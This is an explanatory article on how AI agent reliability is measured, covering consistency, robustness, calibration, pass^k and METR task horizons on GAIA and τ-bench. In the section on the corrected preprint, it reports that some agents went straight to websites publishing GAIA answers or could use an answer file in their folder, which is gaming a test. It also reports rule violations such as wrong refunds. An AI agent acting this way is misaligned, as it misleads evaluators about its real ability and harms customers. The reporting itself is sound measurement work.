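Every agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, or changed the format of the data that tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The researchers used these runs to calculate twelve scores between 0 and 1, divided into four groups.

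| Group | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent succeeds in every run of a task or fails in every run |
| Consistency | Types of action | It uses a similar mix of actions each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes them in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | Its time and cost vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Its accuracy holds up when tools fail |
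| Robustness | Environment | Its accuracy holds up when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Its accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Predictability | Discrimination | It is more confident after successes than after failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Its confidence is near 100% after successes and near 0% after failures |
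| Safety | Compliance | It rarely breaks the rules of the task |
| Safety | Harm | The violations it does commit are minor |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but serious failures.

If an agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

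$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 for outcome consistency if it succeeds in all five attempts, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Five failures also score 1, so a high consistency score is a good sign only when accuracy is also high. On GAIA, the least accurate agent answered only 12.9% of questions correctly but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 79.2% correctly, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

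The formula corrects the February 2026 preprint, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the study's current scores are published. The final version also closed several leaks in GAIA. Some agents had gone straight to websites that published the answers, and the folder an agent worked in had contained a file with the correct answer. The preprint's figures are therefore not comparable with the ones below.

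### How far the scores rose

Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. More accurate agents are nearly always more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, but ten extra points of accuracy go with only about 0.026 of extra reliability.

Comparing successive models from one developer shows progress more clearly. The Gemini scores below come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT scores come from the university's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

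| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
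| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

Accuracy rose more than reliability in every row, but reliability started higher and had less room to rise. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each upgrade closed. By this measure, reliability still lags on GAIA. The two Gemini upgrades closed 61% and 50% of the accuracy gap but only about 38% and 18% of the reliability gap. On τ-bench, the lag shrinks a lot. The three upgrades closed 53%, 37% and 48% of the accuracy gap and about 50%, 26% and 42% of the reliability gap.

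Rabanser and colleagues also found more progress on τ-bench than on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in a simulated booking system than on the open web. GPT-5.5 is an extreme case, with an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench but 0.60 on GAIA.

The consistency column combines two opposite trends. For Gemini Flash on τ-bench, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.86, almost halving the gap to a perfect score. But the newer model varied its actions more from run to run. Its score for using the same types of action fell from 0.83 to 0.75, so the combined consistency score barely moved. A bank that has to audit each step would want predictable actions, but most customers care only whether the refund arrives. Rabanser and colleagues note that varied approaches can be useful and that some users may want to leave out the measure of action consistency.

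### Agents that don't know when they have failed

Predictability rose the most on τ-bench, but part of that rise is really accuracy under another name. The study uses the Brier score as its overall measure of predictability:

$$1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on task $i$, as a fraction, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always reports full confidence, each success adds 0 to the sum and each failure adds 1, so its score equals its accuracy. Such an agent becomes more "predictable" whenever it becomes more accurate, even though the user still can't use its confidence to distinguish successes from failures.

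Gemini Flash comes close to this on τ-bench. Between the older model and the newer one, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8% and the predictability score rose from 0.60 to 0.82. The rise in predictability accounts for about half of the gain in overall reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that they designed the metrics so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise reliability. The predictability score doesn't meet that aim for overconfident agents.

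Faulty tests can also make agents look less predictable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct counts as overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 for predictability on the full set of τ-bench tasks, compared with 0.78 on the 26 verified ones.

Discrimination avoids the problem with overconfidence. It is the chance that the agent gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination fell in all four Gemini comparisons. On GAIA, for example, it dropped from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But on τ-bench it rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

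A more accurate agent may have fewer obvious failures left to notice. Even so, an agent that can't tell good answers from bad ones can't usefully hand the bad ones to a person. This ability, called discrimination, is probably the study's clearest example of a skill that has not kept up with accuracy, and neither an attacker nor a requirement to succeed many times in a row can explain the lag.

### Robustness on its own

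Each robustness score is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The table shows the three scores separately.

| Model | Benchmark | Tools fail | Formats change | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
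| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Most agents cope well with broken tools and changed formats. Their scores on these tests are now too close to the maximum to be very informative, though the researchers tested only a few of the changes agents meet in real use. Agents have more trouble with reworded instructions, which is odd because the meaning stays the same, whereas a broken tool is a real obstacle.

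Newer models handled rewording better in all five comparisons. For Gemini Flash on GAIA, the ratios imply that accuracy on reworded tasks rose 37 points, from about 32% to about 70%, which is slightly more than the gain on the original wording. So resistance to rewording did not lag here.

Across all 15 agents, however, accuracy and the rewording score have a correlation of only about 0.12. One reason is that the rewording score is a ratio, so a weak agent can score high because it has little accuracy to lose. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives this 2024 model a perfect 1.00 for rewording, the same as GPT-5.5, although the model completes only 20.5% of the tasks. τ-bench also has so few tasks that completing one more or one fewer changes accuracy by almost four points, which makes small differences between ratios unreliable.

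### Five successes in a row

Repeated runs lead to two quite different scores. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all $k$ succeed. Pass@k follows the formula for an attacker's repeated attempts, since one success is enough. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass^k for that task is

$$ \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly every time.

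Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Its pass^5 is $0.8^5$, or 33%. If its single-run success rate then rises to 90%, its pass^5 rises to 59%. Pass^5 is much lower than the single-run rate both times, but it rises by 26 points while the single-run rate rises by ten.

Requiring five successes can make progress look slower or faster, depending on the single-run success rate. When that rate goes from 40% to 50%, pass^5 rises only from 1% to 3%. In percentage points, pass^5 rises more slowly than the single-run rate until that rate reaches about 67%, and faster afterwards. The gap between them is widest at that point, where pass^5 is only 13%. An agent that improves steadily will therefore seem to fall behind on consistency at first and catch up later, even though it remains the same kind of system.

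The example assumes that all tasks are equally hard. The table shows what happens if they aren't.

| How success varies between tasks | pass^5 at 80% average | pass^5 at 90% average |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has the same chance of success | 33% | 59% |
| Half always succeed, and the other half improve from 60% to 80% | 54% | 66% |
| Every task either always succeeds or always fails | 80% | 90% |

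For a given average success rate, pass^5 (the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task) is lowest when all tasks are equally difficult. It equals the average when the agent always fails the same tasks and always solves the rest. Accuracy can therefore rise while consistency falls. An agent that always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 80%. If a new version succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^5 is 59%.

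Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 79.2% accuracy on GAIA, and if all the questions were equally hard, its pass^5 would be 31%. But its outcome consistency of 0.84 implies that it got about 59% to 74% of the questions right in all five runs. Most of its failures are on questions it usually gets wrong, so the simple formula greatly exaggerates how erratic it is.

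On GAIA, the consistency scores imply that two runs of the same question would end differently about 25% of the time for GPT-5.5, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both had the same number of runs, so the difference comes partly from the systems. It also comes partly from accuracy, since GPT-5.5 scored 62.8% and had more room for mixed results.

If an agent has mixed results on any task, its score will necessarily be lower when it must succeed on all five runs than when it gets a single run. The size of the gap depends on whether its failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread over many. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. But weak models can also be consistent because they fail every time, so the finding doesn't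 show that using a larger model makes an agent worse at repeating its successes.

Their test may also understate the variation people see in practice. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero wherever the model allowed it, but an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. For its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it recorded how long skilled people took on a range of software and research tasks, then had models attempt them. It fitted a curve to each model's results, which has roughly the form

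$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% horizon, $h_{50}$, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, $h_{80}$, is the shorter length at which the model succeeds four times in five. Putting $p = 0.8$ into the formula gives

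$$\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}}=4^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ stays the same from one generation to the next, both horizons grow at the same rate and the 80% measure lags by a constant amount of time. If $\beta$ falls, the lag widens.

Both horizons doubled about every seven months up to early 2025, so the lag was roughly constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. That is a gap of two doublings, so the 80% horizon was about 14 months behind. The ratio became less stable late in 2025.

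| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold and the 80% horizon less than twofold. This apparent widening of the lag depends mostly on Opus 4.5, and METR's range for that model's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20. METR attributed the large ratio between the model's two horizons to its unusual success on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Models have become far stronger since, so figures from 2025 can't show whether the two horizons are growing at the same rate now.

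A stricter standard can lower a score a great deal without slowing its growth. For most of the period METR studied, the 80% horizon was shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled just as often. The 80% horizon doesn't measure consistency, though, because a model could reach 80% whether its failures are scattered over many tasks or always occur on the same few.

### Would higher accuracy be enough?

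Rabanser and colleagues accept that, at the limit, reliability stops being a separate problem from accuracy, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But they think agents are far from that limit. For unsupervised work in high-stakes settings, they estimate that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999%, and none of the 15 agents averages above 80.0%.

How soon agents could become fully reliable depends on the shape of the trend. In their post on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues say that extending its straight trend line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their expectation is also a guess, but it is more plausible than a straight line, which would soon exceed 100%.

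Progress has also been uneven, which fits the argument about effort. Calibration has improved noticeably and the newest models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for calibration and rule-following, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it. If the guess is right, discrimination and consistency could improve quickly once developers train for them too.
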